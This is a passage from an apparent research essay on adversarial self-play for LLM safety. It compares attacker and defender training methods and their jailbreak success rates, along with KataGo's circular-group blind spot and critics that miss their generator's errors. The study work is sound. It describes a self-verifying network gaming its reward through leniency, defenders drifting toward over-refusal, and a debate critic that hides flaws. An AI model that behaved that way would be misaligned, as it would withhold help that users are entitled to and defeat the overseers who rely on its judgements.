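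La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that neither part removes distributional coupling. They add that the theorem doesn't prove that training converges, reaches an equilibrium or produces a safe model.

The same paper extends the method to multi-turn attacks and to three newer models. Each trained role improved against an untrained opponent in all three models. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on held-out seeds.

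| Model | Neither role trained | Attacker trained | Defender trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 17.0 | 29.0 | 7.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63.0 | 74.3 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.5 | 17.3 | 4.6 |

Both roles can learn when they have separate adapters. But these runs were not repeated with shared weights, so we can't tell whether sharing would have stopped either role from learning.

### Stronger attackers with separate adapters

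*The Attacker in the Mirror* compares separate adapters with Self-RedTeam. La Malfa and colleagues gave each attacker the same 100 harmful requests to rewrite and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the defender's reply provided substantive harmful help. In one test, both attackers faced the untrained base model. In the other, called cross-play, each method's attacker faced the other method's defender. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

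| Defender | Self-RedTeam attacker, 3B | Separate-adapter attacker, 3B | Self-RedTeam attacker, 7B | Separate-adapter attacker, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 18 | 35 | 9 | 24 |
| The other method's defender | 6 | 17 | 6 | 18 |

The attackers with separate adapters did two to three times as well in every comparison, but the margins of error are wide because each test used only a hundred prompts. If we treat the two attackers' results as independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 5 to 29 points for the 17-point lead against the 3B base model, and about 5 to 25 points for the 15-point lead at 7B. These intervals don't include the variation we would expect between training runs.

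The test against the base model is more informative because both attackers face the same defender. In cross-play, a high success rate could come from a strong attacker or a weak defender. Most of the gap in cross-play could come from the attackers, although La Malfa and colleagues take the results as evidence that Self-RedTeam's defender is much more permissive.

At 7B, the Self-RedTeam attacker's success rate falls from 9% to 6% when it faces the separate-adapter defender instead of the base model. The separate-adapter attacker's rate falls from 24% to 18% when it faces Self-RedTeam's defender. These are reductions of about a third and a quarter, so neither defender looks much more permissive than the other. At 3B, however, the separate-adapter defender does better, reducing the rate by two-thirds, compared with about half for Self-RedTeam's defender.

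Attackers trained with separate adapters also wrote much longer attacks than Self-RedTeam's. Their attacks averaged 233 tokens (words or parts of words) at 3B and 251 at 7B, compared with 59 and 90 for Self-RedTeam. La Malfa and colleagues consider length and variety of wording key factors in the adapters' success. If shared updates kept Self-RedTeam's attacks short, that would support their case, but differences in the training settings could also explain the attacks' length.

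GPT-5.4 also reviewed the attacks and found that the 3B Self-RedTeam attacker often wrote advice on improving a prompt instead of an actual prompt, which explains part of the gap at 3B. This problem was much smaller at 7B, but the separate adapters still had a clear lead there.

### A defensive advantage that fades with size

If shared updates weaken the attacker, the defender should get less useful practice and end up weaker too. Results on standard benchmarks fit this prediction for the smallest model but not for the largest. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded in La Malfa and colleagues' own tests, where the rates differ somewhat from those of Liu and colleagues.

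| Model | Attack set | Base model | Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | WildGuardTest | 28.2 | 23.4 | 12.2 |
| 3B | WildJailbreak | 94.9 | 88.5 | 72.1 |
| 3B | DAN | 67.7 | 60.3 | 32.0 |
| 3B | HarmBench | 24.1 | 15.6 | 8.8 |
| 7B | WildGuardTest | 27.9 | 17.8 | 16.9 |
| 7B | WildJailbreak | 89.7 | 72.6 | 75.6 |
| 7B | DAN | 61.3 | 42.3 | 38.3 |
| 7B | HarmBench | 23.4 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
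| 14B | WildGuardTest | 14.6 | 11.6 | 13.1 |
| 14B | WildJailbreak | 84.5 | 66.1 | 70.6 |
| 14B | DAN | 64.7 | 46.7 | 44.6 |
| 14B | HarmBench | 11.9 | 5.6 | 9.3 |

Separate adapters do better than Self-RedTeam on all four attack sets at 3B. Results are mixed at 7B, and Self-RedTeam is ahead on three of the four at 14B. On StrongREJECT, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, separate adapters do better at all three sizes, although their lead at 14B is only 4.7 points.

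One explanation is that larger networks have more room to keep the two roles apart. Another is that training every weight damages a small model for reasons unrelated to the opposed roles. Self-RedTeam reduced the 3B model's average score on five reasoning benchmarks from 74.5% to 67.1%, while separate adapters left it at 73.8%. At 14B, all three versions scored between 87% and 88%. The adapters' advantage in reasoning therefore fades with size, like their advantage in defence, as we would expect if training every weight were the problem.

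La Malfa and colleagues also claim that separate adapters cause fewer unnecessary refusals of harmless requests, but their paper doesn't reliably support this. It gives two different compliance scores for its own 7B model, 88.4% and 91.5%, and two for its 14B model.

### The missing shared-adapter run

Self-RedTeam trains all the weights of one model for both roles, while Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play trains a small adapter for each role. A comparison between them therefore varies the kind of training as well as whether the roles share trained weights. The learning schedules also differ, since La Malfa and colleagues used separate warm-up schedules for the two adapters and set the defender's learning rate to three times the attacker's.

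These settings can matter more than separation does. At 3B, La Malfa and colleagues also trained a pair of rank-16 adapters, half the rank of the pair in the table above. Both pairs remove update coupling completely. After 100 steps, the percentages of successful attacks were:

| Attack set | Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters, rank 16 | Separate adapters, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 88.5 | 86.7 | 72.1 |
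| DAN | 60.3 | 52.0 | 32.0 |

Doubling the adapters' rank helped much more than moving from Self-RedTeam to the smaller adapters. Larger adapters were not always better, though. At 7B, the rank-32 adapters worked normally at step 50, but by step 100 training had collapsed and the model's scores were useless, so separate weights don't guarantee stable training either.

The simplest way to isolate the effect of weight sharing would be to compare one adapter trained for both roles with two separate adapters, using the same frozen base, rewards and learning rates. Since two adapters have twice as many trainable weights as one, the experiment should also include a shared adapter of twice the rank. La Malfa and colleagues list results for five adapter configurations in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, all with a separate adapter for each role. *Reflections and Fragments* doesn't include a shared adapter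 either.

### AdvGame

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, train the attacker and defender as two separate, complete models. They argue that sharing weights can mix up the roles' objectives and make attacks less varied. They also argue that a model able to write harmful attacks under the right instructions can't be a safe defender, which would be a reason to separate the roles even if their gradients never conflicted.

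Their system, AdvGame, changes three other things:

- **The reward is not zero-sum.** The attacker succeeds if the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. In a zero-sum game, it could also win by making the defender write gibberish.
- **The judge compares pairs.** It chooses the better of two replies instead of giving each one a score.
- **Averaged models write the training text.** Each role's text comes from a moving average of its recent weights, which smooths out sudden changes.

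The full AdvGame system did far better than Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues also tested versions without some of these features. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks against Qwen2.5 7B.

| System | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| AdvGame with direct scores (GRPO) | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
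| Full AdvGame, but scoring replies one at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| Full AdvGame, but without averaged models | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The GRPO version is the closest to Self-RedTeam, differing mainly in that it uses separate models and a reward that isn't zero-sum. Together, these differences account for only a small part of the full system's advantage on HarmBench and DAN, but more than half of it on WildJailbreak. We can't tell how much of the WildJailbreak share comes from separating the models.

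Without averaged models, AdvGame does worse than Self-RedTeam on both HarmBench and WildJailbreak, even though its roles share no weights. Separate models are therefore not enough to produce a strong defender. None of these tests puts AdvGame's two roles in one network, so they don't show whether separation is necessary.

### MAGIC

Wen, He and colleagues (2026) also train two separate models in *MAGIC*, and write that sharing parameters "inevitably leads to gradient conflicts". The cosines in *Reflections and Fragments* are evidence of a conflict within conversations, but they don't show that it does much harm.

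MAGIC differs from Self-RedTeam in several other ways. Its attacker first learns from worked examples of rewritten prompts. The two models then take turns training while the other is frozen. The defender doesn't train on ordinary questions alongside the contest, and the judge is a different classifier, Qwen3Guard.

On Qwen2.5 7B, MAGIC reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks to 19.8%, compared with 44.2% for Self-RedTeam. Wen and colleagues also trained versions without some parts of the system:

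| System | Successful WildJailbreak attacks (%) | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70.1 | 99.2 |
| Self-RedTeam | 44.2 | 98.0 |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8 | 96.8 |
| MAGIC with a frozen attacker | 12.7 | 91.6 |
| Defender trained with no attacker | 12.7 | 49.6 |

The last two versions allowed even fewer successful attacks than the full system. One of them trained the defender with no attacker at all, so separating the two roles' weights can't explain its low attack success rate. That defender refused about half of the harmless requests, so it isn't a good model overall, but the one trained against a frozen attacker still answered 91.6% of them. This suggests that much of MAGIC's lead over Self-RedTeam comes from how it trains the defender. The learning attacker seems to help mainly by reducing unnecessary refusals.

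The choice of judge probably increases the gap as well. Wen and colleagues used Qwen3Guard both to reward MAGIC's defender and to score these tests, while Self-RedTeam trained with another classifier. MAGIC led by 18 points when Qwen3Guard scored responses to HarmBench's adversarial prompts. When GPT-4o judged five automated attack methods on HarmBench requests, MAGIC led on all five, by only 4 to 12 points. The attacks were also different, so we can't attribute the whole change to the judge.

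## Weaknesses that both roles miss

The Go program KataGo, which learned by having one network play both colours, plays far better than any human. It still had a weakness that novices can easily learn to avoid. The network's features responded to the positions that exposed this weakness, but neither side had learned how dangerous those positions were, and self-play rarely produced games that would have taught this. Language models also miss errors that they can recognise in other circumstances. This is good evidence that they leave knowledge unused, but it doesn't explain the errors they never recognise.

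### How to tell the explanations apart

Weaknesses that are not represented, not used or never tried should respond differently to the same tests.

| Test | Not represented | Not used | Never tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a probe on the frozen network and test it on new kinds of cases | Fails | Succeeds | Could go either way |
| Change the role's instructions | Little effect | Often helps | Little effect, unless the role then tries new inputs |
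| Train on a few examples | Fixes mainly those examples | Fixes similar cases too | Fixes similar cases if the right features exist |

The same weakness can have more than one cause. If a network never trains on a certain kind of position, it is unlikely to learn features for it.

### Circular groups in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group by filling the last of its liberties, the empty points next to it. Sometimes a group forms a ring around some of the opponent's stones, and KataGo often evaluates such a ring as safe when the opponent can capture it.

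KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. KataGo uses the network to search ahead before each move, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a separate network, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary started from random weights, and its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. It won nearly every game at search levels where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

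| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary loses to amateurs at Go, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misevaluates circular groups. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before it lost the group.

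The adversary had advantages besides its own weights that may explain why it found the weakness. Its opponent never changed, so a successful tactic kept earning rewards. The adversary could also run KataGo's network to predict the replies to its moves, and its random starting weights led it to explore more.

A more direct test would be to train a copy of KataGo against a frozen KataGo. If the copy learned to capture circular groups, shared starting features would not have been the obstacle to finding this weakness. Wang and colleagues didn't start from KataGo's weights, because they assumed an attacker wouldn't have access to them.

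### What retraining repaired

In December 2022, KataGo's training began starting about 0.08% of self-play games from positions with circular groups. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 5.9% of games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 games when KataGo used 1,600 visits.

This repair worked mainly against the adversary that prompted it. After Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further, the adversary won 47% of games against the new KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing circular groups. Its win rate against the old KataGo fell from 97% to 56%, so it had adapted to mistakes specific to the new version.

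*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested KataGo after more of this training, along with two other defences. The first was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat an adversary and a new adversary then learned to beat KataGo. The second was a new Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer. Circular attacks succeeded against every version. *Beyond the Board*, a post from the research organisation FAR.AI, also gives a result for the December 2023 network with more search.

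| Defence | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training from circular positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network with more search | 65,536 | 27% |
| Training from circular positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against new adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine-round defence is the most informative about exploration. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary, so it met circular groups often. It quickly learned to win more than 95% of these games at 256 visits, and it usually beat the earlier adversaries too. But it kept losing to new adversaries that changed the size or position of the ring, or the stones inside it.

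To a human, these changes are subtle and make the ring no harder to defend. KataGo seems to have learned about particular kinds of rings without learning a general rule, much as the critic in the medicine example learned about one medicine at a time. Lack of practice can't fully explain this.

The defence had some value. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary against the final network, using less than 5% as much computation as the network's own training. This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

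### Could the network read circular groups?

Tseng and colleagues report that KataGo's developer suggested the network had learned a local way of judging groups that fails on larger ones. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which information spreads mainly between neighbouring points, one layer at a time.

A simple local method of counting liberties would be to pass a running total from stone to stone, adding each stone's own liberties along the way. This works if the stones form a line, but in a ring the total comes back to where it started and the network may count the same liberties again. A ring of eight stones with one liberty each would appear to have 8 liberties after one lap and 16 after two. The network would then greatly overestimate how safe the ring is.

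If this is right, a network that can combine information from distant points should do better. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on the same million human games. One was purely convolutional, and the other also had transformer blocks, which let information pass between any two points on the board. Wang and colleagues' original adversary then played both networks, starting from 24 positions with circular groups. It won 70.4% of games against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one.

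Both networks learned from the same games, so the gap in how well they read these groups evidently comes from the type of network. But the adversary had not trained against either network, and such training makes a large difference. Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary at 512 visits, but even with far more search it lost 78% to a version trained against it.

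Wang and colleagues also examined KataGo's network by comparing pairs of boards that differed by only one or two stones, so that the ring was complete on one board and broken on the other. The change had almost no effect on which groups were safe or what the best move was, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

For that to happen, the network's features must differ between the two boards. Wang and colleagues found a strong difference in a few channels of layer 26. A channel is one feature computed at every point of the board. The difference disappeared when the ring was already broken on both boards. They studied a version of KataGo from before the retraining, so the network already had features that responded to rings.

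Tseng and colleagues write that leading Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes)" that amateurs easily learn. Measurements by Wang and colleagues suggest, more narrowly, that KataGo represented something about the shape but had no feature that reliably separated doomed rings from safe ones. The comparison covered only a handful of boards, so even this conclusion is tentative.

A probe could test this, like the one Ju and colleagues used for ladders, another Go pattern that can stretch across the whole board. They froze each network and trained only a new output to predict whether the threatened stones would escape. The predictions were right for 59.2% of ladders with the convolutional network and 80.0% with the mixed one. Half the ladders ended in escape, and uncertain predictions counted as wrong.

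Researchers could freeze KataGo's weights and train a similar output to separate doomed rings from safe ones. If the output worked on rings of unfamiliar shapes, KataGo would have represented the danger without using that information. If it failed, the network might still contain the information in a form that a simple probe can't extract.

### Why self-play rarely corrected the mistake

Large circular groups are rare in normal games. Tseng and colleagues also suggest that playing only against an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may discourage exploration.

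A shared misjudgement might cause both roles to miss a weakness. Suppose White can capture a ring of black stones, but only after a long sequence of moves, and the network wrongly gives Black a 99% chance of winning if White continues with this plan. White uses the same network, so it gives itself a 1% chance. If another move seems to offer a 5% chance, White will choose that move instead. The error that leaves Black's stones in danger therefore also keeps White from capturing them.

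White can escape this problem if its search reaches the capture. Wang and colleagues examined six positions in which the capture came three moves after KataGo's decisive mistake. KataGo chose a losing move in all six with 1,600 visits, but found a correct move in five of them with 500,000 visits and in the sixth with 2.5 million. But in five other positions, from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

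The two explanations probably reinforce each other. The network evaluates circular groups incorrectly, so neither side tries to capture them, and training then provides few examples that could correct the error.

Giving Black and White separate weights might not have prevented this. The adversary also beat two other strong Go programs, Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%, without training against either. These rates are low, but striking for a player that loses to amateurs. A human expert also used a circular attack to beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Neither program shares weights with KataGo, but both learned in a similar way. If two separate networks both evaluate a ring as safe, neither will try to capture it from the other.

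### How far the Go case applies to a generator and a critic

Black and White in Go follow nearly identical rules and need the same skills, so what the network learns playing one colour applies directly to the other. A generator and a critic have different tasks and instructions, so the critic may use features that the generator ignores. We should therefore expect a shared blind spot to be more likely in Go.

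But in Go, unlike in most tasks for language models, the rules always determine who won, so they serve as an outside judge that is never wrong. KataGo's blind spot survived anyway, because even a perfect judge can only score games that get played. A critic with an unreliable judge would face this problem as well as the judge's errors.

### When a critic repeats the generator's errors

We can measure the blind spots two language models share by how often they get the same questions wrong. Suppose a generator and a critic each get 20% of questions wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on 4% of questions, and the critic would miss a fifth of the generator's errors. If they are both wrong on the same 12% of questions, the critic misses three-fifths of the generator's errors, even though its overall accuracy is the same.

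Cohen's kappa is a standard way to correct for the overlap we would expect by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{a-e}{1-e}.$$

Here $a$ is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, and $e$ is what that share would be if their errors were independent. In the example, $e = 0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. If the models are both wrong on 12% of questions, they are both right on 72%, so $a = 0.84$ and $\kappa = 0.5$. A kappa of 0 means that their errors overlap no more than they would by chance, and 1 means that they are wrong on exactly the same questions.

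Young cites Goel and colleagues (2025), who found empirically that similarity between models undermines AI oversight, and offers the theorem on shared representations as an explanation. But a critic that misses many errors doesn't necessarily make the *same* errors as the generator. For example, a critic that accepts half of all answers at random would miss half of any generator's errors.

To detect a shared blind spot, researchers need to compare how well a critic judges answers from different generators. *Verification Mirage* made this comparison and found that models are more lenient towards their own wrong answers, which is better evidence of a shared blind spot than a high miss rate alone.

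Asking the critic more questions helps less if its errors are related. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, replace a single verdict on an answer with a checklist of $K$ yes-or-no questions and average the results. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average is at most $1/(4K)$. They note that correlated errors reduce this benefit, and we can work out by how much. If each judgement has a variance of 1/4 and every pair has a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is

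$$\frac14\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

With ten questions, the variance is 0.025 if the errors are independent but 0.1375 if $\rho = 0.5$. At that correlation, ten judgements are less informative than two independent ones, and adding more questions cannot bring the variance below 0.125.

Dash and colleagues also trained one network as both generator and verifier, and used the verifier's judgements to set the reward. They argue that the verifier may be most overconfident about the answers the generator produces most easily. A verifier can therefore do well on a general test and still be unreliable on the answers it sees in training.

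They measured the results on IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, such as length limits. In a simple version of the training, the network's score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400, while the reward rose. They attribute the rise in reward to the verifier approving almost everything.

This collapse is weak evidence of missing features. Training changed both the generator and the verifier, so the verifier may have stopped using distinctions it could make at the start. Unlike a critic in a zero-sum contest, it also received no reward for rejecting a bad answer. Dash and colleagues reduced the problem by training the verifier on labelled examples and penalising it for approving everything.

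### Errors that a model corrects only in someone else's text

In *Self-Correction Bench*, models often corrected an error only when it appeared as someone else's. This blind spot is the clearest evidence that models have knowledge they don't use. It supports using the same network as a critic, since a change of role alone could expose many of the generator's errors.

But we can't learn much from these experiments about the errors that *both* roles miss. Suppose a model makes 100 errors. It corrects 30 of them however we present them, corrects another 50 only when they appear as someone else's, and doesn't correct the other 20 either way. The model has the knowledge to correct the 50 but doesn't always use it. The other 20 could be errors that the network doesn't represent, or errors that it would detect with better instructions.

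If a probe like that of Gekhman and colleagues could identify those 20, more training as a critic might be enough. Otherwise, a critic with different knowledge or access to outside sources would be a better choice.

### What stronger attackers imply about the base network

Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play trained attackers with separate adapters, and they clearly outperformed Self-RedTeam's. The adapters are small compared with the frozen base model, so most of the knowledge behind these attacks probably came from the base. This suggests the base already supported much of what Self-RedTeam's attacker failed to do.

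Full training can also change the attacker's features at least as freely as an adapter can. If an adapter changes a weight matrix from $W$ to $W + BC$, full training could have reached the same matrix by changing $W$ directly. Self-RedTeam's weaker attacker could therefore have represented the better attacks, but training probably didn't find them, perhaps because the same weights also had to defend, or because the training settings differed.

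However, the base may not have had every feature that the stronger attackers used. An adapter in one layer reads combinations of existing features, and later layers can turn these into new features. For example, the base might have one feature for sedatives and another for alcohol, but none for the two together. An adapter could add the two features and subtract 1, which gives a positive result only if both are present. The next layer could then use this result as a feature for the dangerous combination.

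The higher success rates also don't measure how many different weaknesses the attackers found. An attacker could double its success rate by exploiting one familiar weakness more reliably. And if neither attacker ever exploited a particular weakness, we can't infer from their success rates whether the base represents it.

Researchers could test the inference more directly with the stronger attacker's prompts. They could record the original base model's activations as it reads each prompt, then train a probe on them to predict which prompts succeeded. If the probe also worked on kinds of attacks it wasn't trained on, the base model would already represent what made them succeed. If a probe worked only on the adapted network's activations, the adapter probably added something the base model lacked.

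## How the roles come to accommodate each other

A critic that can expose a fault may still end up raising only the faults that the generator already handles. Several mechanisms can cause this, most of which also affect separate networks. Sharing weights matters most when the network also sets its own reward, because training can then raise the reward by making the network's verdicts more lenient.

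### Why accommodation needs no payoff

Accommodation is a lasting adjustment in which each role produces what the other already handles. Opposite rewards rule out collusion, which is coordination that raises both roles' rewards, but they do not rule out accommodation. The two can look alike in a transcript, since in either case the attacker might keep sending prompts that the defender easily refuses.

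If the two rewards sum to zero in every round, any change that gives the attacker 0.2 more gives the defender 0.2 less. No outcome is better for both roles, so an agreement can't benefit both. The exception is when they predict different outcomes. If the attacker predicts that the judge will call a certain reply harmful and the defender predicts that the judge will call it harmless, both predict a higher reward if the defender gives it. Sharing weights probably makes such disagreements rarer than they would be between two unrelated networks, which helps keep the roles opposed.

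Accommodation can happen even if neither role benefits from it. In a game of matching pennies where both roles share one parameter, the attacker would gain by switching topics, but the defender's half of the update cancels the change that would make it switch. A missing feature can have a similar effect, because the attacker can't target a weakness without a feature that identifies it. Other causes come from the reward and the training data, and these can affect separate networks too.

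### When refusing everything satisfies both roles

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa et al.) describes two very different equilibria of the same red-teaming game. An unsafe reply earns the defender −1, a refusal earns 0, and only a helpful reply to a harmless prompt can earn more than 0.

Suppose the attacker sends only malicious prompts and the defender refuses everything. A defender that always refuses gets 0 whatever the prompt, so the attacker can't do better by changing its prompts. The defender can't do better by changing its responses, because 0 is the most it can earn on malicious prompts. This is therefore an equilibrium.

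Now replace this defender with an ideal one, which La Malfa and colleagues call an oracle. It gives the best possible reply to every prompt, so it stays safe on malicious prompts and answers harmless ones helpfully. The attacker still does best by sending only malicious prompts, because any other prompt would earn the defender a positive reward. This is an equilibrium too. If a helpful answer to a harmless prompt earns 1, the defender's rewards are:

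| Defender | Malicious prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 |
| Ideal | 0 | 1 |

The attacker never sends a harmless prompt at either equilibrium, so the last column never affects the score. The defender's expected payoff is 0 at both equilibria, although La Malfa and colleagues present them as its lowest and highest expected payoffs. The two defenders differ only in how they would answer prompts the attacker never sends, so the training reward does not favor the useful one.

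A few harmless prompts break the tie. If they make up 1% of the attacker's prompts, the ideal defender averages 0.01, and refusing everything is no longer the best strategy. Self-RedTeam's harmless seeds and its penalty for unnecessary refusals work the same way. La Malfa and colleagues restrict the attacker to strategies close to a reference attacker, and prove that moving a share $\delta$ of its probability to other prompts changes the defender's average by at most $2\delta$. That limit still allows a gain of 0.01, so they also assume that the attacker never lets the defender earn a positive average.

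The argument doesn't depend on weights, so two separate networks have the same two equilibria. *Reflections and Fragments* extends the result to conversations of several turns, in a game that scores only malicious conversations. If refusing at every turn is always safe, a defender that does so is in equilibrium with *every* attacker, including one that makes no effort. La Malfa and colleagues therefore suggest looking instead among the defenders that never produce a harmful conversation for the one that is most helpful in the worst case.

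Their experiments show a mild form of the problem in defenders with separate adapters. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests that each model refused.

| Model | Test set | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | AdvBench | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | WildJailbreak | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | AdvBench | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | WildJailbreak | 0.1 | 10.6 |

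These defenders are far from refusing everything, and Gemma's rates varied a lot between checkpoints. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa et al.) attributes Self-RedTeam's unnecessary refusals to conflicting gradients. But refusals still rose with these adapters, which rule out update coupling, so conflicting gradients can't be the only cause.

### Common rewards inside an apparent contest

Most training rewards are only partly opposed. We can split any pair of rewards, $J_A$ for the attacker and $J_D$ for the defender, into a contest part $U$ and a common part $C$:

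$$U=\tfrac12(J_A-J_D),\qquad C=\tfrac12(J_A+J_D).$$

The attacker gets $U + C$ and the defender gets $-U + C$, where $U$ is the contest part of the reward and $C$ is the common part. For example, if the attacker gets 0.7 and the defender gets −0.3, $U$ is 0.5 and $C$ is 0.2. In a strictly zero-sum game, $C$ is always zero.

Formatting bonuses and penalties for drifting from a reference model also add to the common part. Self-RedTeam and Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play both use drift penalties, which can keep a role from adopting a better tactic. If a new tactic would raise the attacker's contest reward by 0.05 but add 0.06 in penalties, the attacker will keep its old tactic, and the defender will get less practice.

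However, these terms give neither role a reason to *help* the other, because each term depends only on what one role writes. If we subtract the defender's bonuses and penalties from the attacker's reward, and the attacker's from the defender's, the rewards sum to zero. Neither role controls the amount we subtracted from its reward, so its best choices stay the same.

A common reward that depends on what both roles do is more concerning. *Reflections and Fragments* analyses one in Proposition G.1. At the end of a malicious conversation, the judge gives one of four verdicts, each with a fixed common part.

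| Verdict | Meaning | Common part $C$ | Sum of both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | The attack worked | 0 | 0 |
| Partial | The attack made some progress | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Refusal | The defender refused a genuine attack | −0.15 | −0.30 |
| Defanged | The attacker posed no real threat | −0.50 | −1.00 |

The judge also scores progress towards harm at each turn, but the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses from these scores, so they add nothing to $C$.

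La Malfa and colleagues use these values to work out how far the real game is from a zero-sum one. In an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, neither role can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own strategy. If the roles reach such an equilibrium under the real rewards, neither can gain more than $\varepsilon + \Delta$ by switching in the zero-sum game, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the largest and smallest values of $C$. The bound includes $\Delta$ because a switch might raise a role's contest reward by as much as $\Delta$ and lower the common part by the same amount, leaving its real reward unchanged.

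The proposition gives $\Delta = 0.50$, but its listed values give $0.10 - (-0.50) = 0.60$. The 0.50 figure would be correct only if the judge never gave a partial verdict. The proof still works with 0.60, but the guarantee is weaker than stated.

This common part also discourages the attacker from accommodating the defender with defanged attacks, because these give the two roles their lowest total reward. Partial progress gives the highest total, although the proposition doesn't show whether both roles would prefer it to a refusal.

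In debate, a well-meant penalty on both sides for undecided debates can give both a reason to hide a flaw. Suppose the critic notices a serious flaw that is hard to explain. If it doesn't raise the flaw, it wins 40% of the time and the generator wins 60%. If it does, each side wins 35% of the time and the judge can't decide in the other 30%. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. The table shows the average rewards under two rules for undecided debates.

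| Rule for undecided debates | Critic says nothing | Critic raises the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Both get 0 | Critic −0.2, generator +0.2 | Critic 0, generator 0 |
| Both get −1 | Critic −0.2, generator +0.2 | Critic −0.3, generator −0.3 |

Under the first rule, the game is zero-sum and the critic raises the flaw. The second rule makes silence better for both sides, even though it might seem like a sensible way to encourage clear arguments. A bonus for both debaters when the judge likes both answers could have a similar effect. Two separate networks would have the same reasons to stay silent.

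### A network that approves its own answers

The risk is greater when the critic's verdict is the reward and both roles benefit from a favorable one. Dash and colleagues studied this case in *Soft-SVeRL*, where the reward is the fraction of checklist items that the network marks as satisfied in its own response. For a letter, one item might be that it has fewer than 100 words. Sharing the network removes the need for a separate verifier.

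Let $\rho_\theta(x,y)$ be the score that the network gives its response $y$ to a request $x$. The slope of the average score has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\rho_\theta(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}\big[\rho_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\rho_\theta(x,y)\big].$$

The first part makes highly rated responses more likely. The second raises the ratings of responses that the network already writes, and it would be zero if the verifier were fixed. Only the first part can improve the responses. Dash and colleagues point out that the measured reward doesn't show which part raised it, and that it may be easier for the network to become more lenient than to write better responses.

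This apparently happened in the simple version of the training, where the IFEval score fell by almost 19 points while the reward rose. In another experiment, Dash and colleagues used a fixed copy of the starting network as the verifier. After 200 steps, the trained network scored 73.8%, almost exactly its starting score. The fixed verifier had the same starting features as the generator, so shared features might explain why the network didn't improve. But the score fell sharply only when the verifier could change too. The comparison isn't exact, because the run with the sharp fall lasted 400 steps.

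Two separate networks could collapse in the same way if the verifier earned reward for every approval. Shared weights add another risk, because an update to the generator can make the verifier more lenient even if nothing rewards the verifier directly.

Dash and colleagues' remedy has three parts:

- **Repeated votes.** The network judges each checklist item several times, which makes the reward less noisy.
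- **Training as a verifier.** The network also practises on labelled examples. In some versions, it practises on its own recent responses too, and treats an item as satisfied if at least 75% of the votes say so and as failed if at most 37.5% do.
- **A penalty for leniency.** If a response doesn't pass every item, the trainer penalises the "yes" votes on items where the vote was not a unanimous "no".

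After 100 steps, the IFEval scores were:

| Version | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9 |
| Labelled examples, 3 votes, strong penalty | 74.8 |
| Labelled examples, 3 votes, weaker penalty | 75.6 |
| Labelled examples and recent responses, 3 votes | 76.3 |
| Labelled examples and recent responses, 8 votes | 77.0 |

The remedy turned a large loss into a gain of about 3 points. But these runs were a quarter as long as the one that collapsed, so we don't know whether they would have stayed stable. A separate, larger verifier, GPT-OSS-20B, brought the generator to 82.4% after 200 steps without any of these protections.

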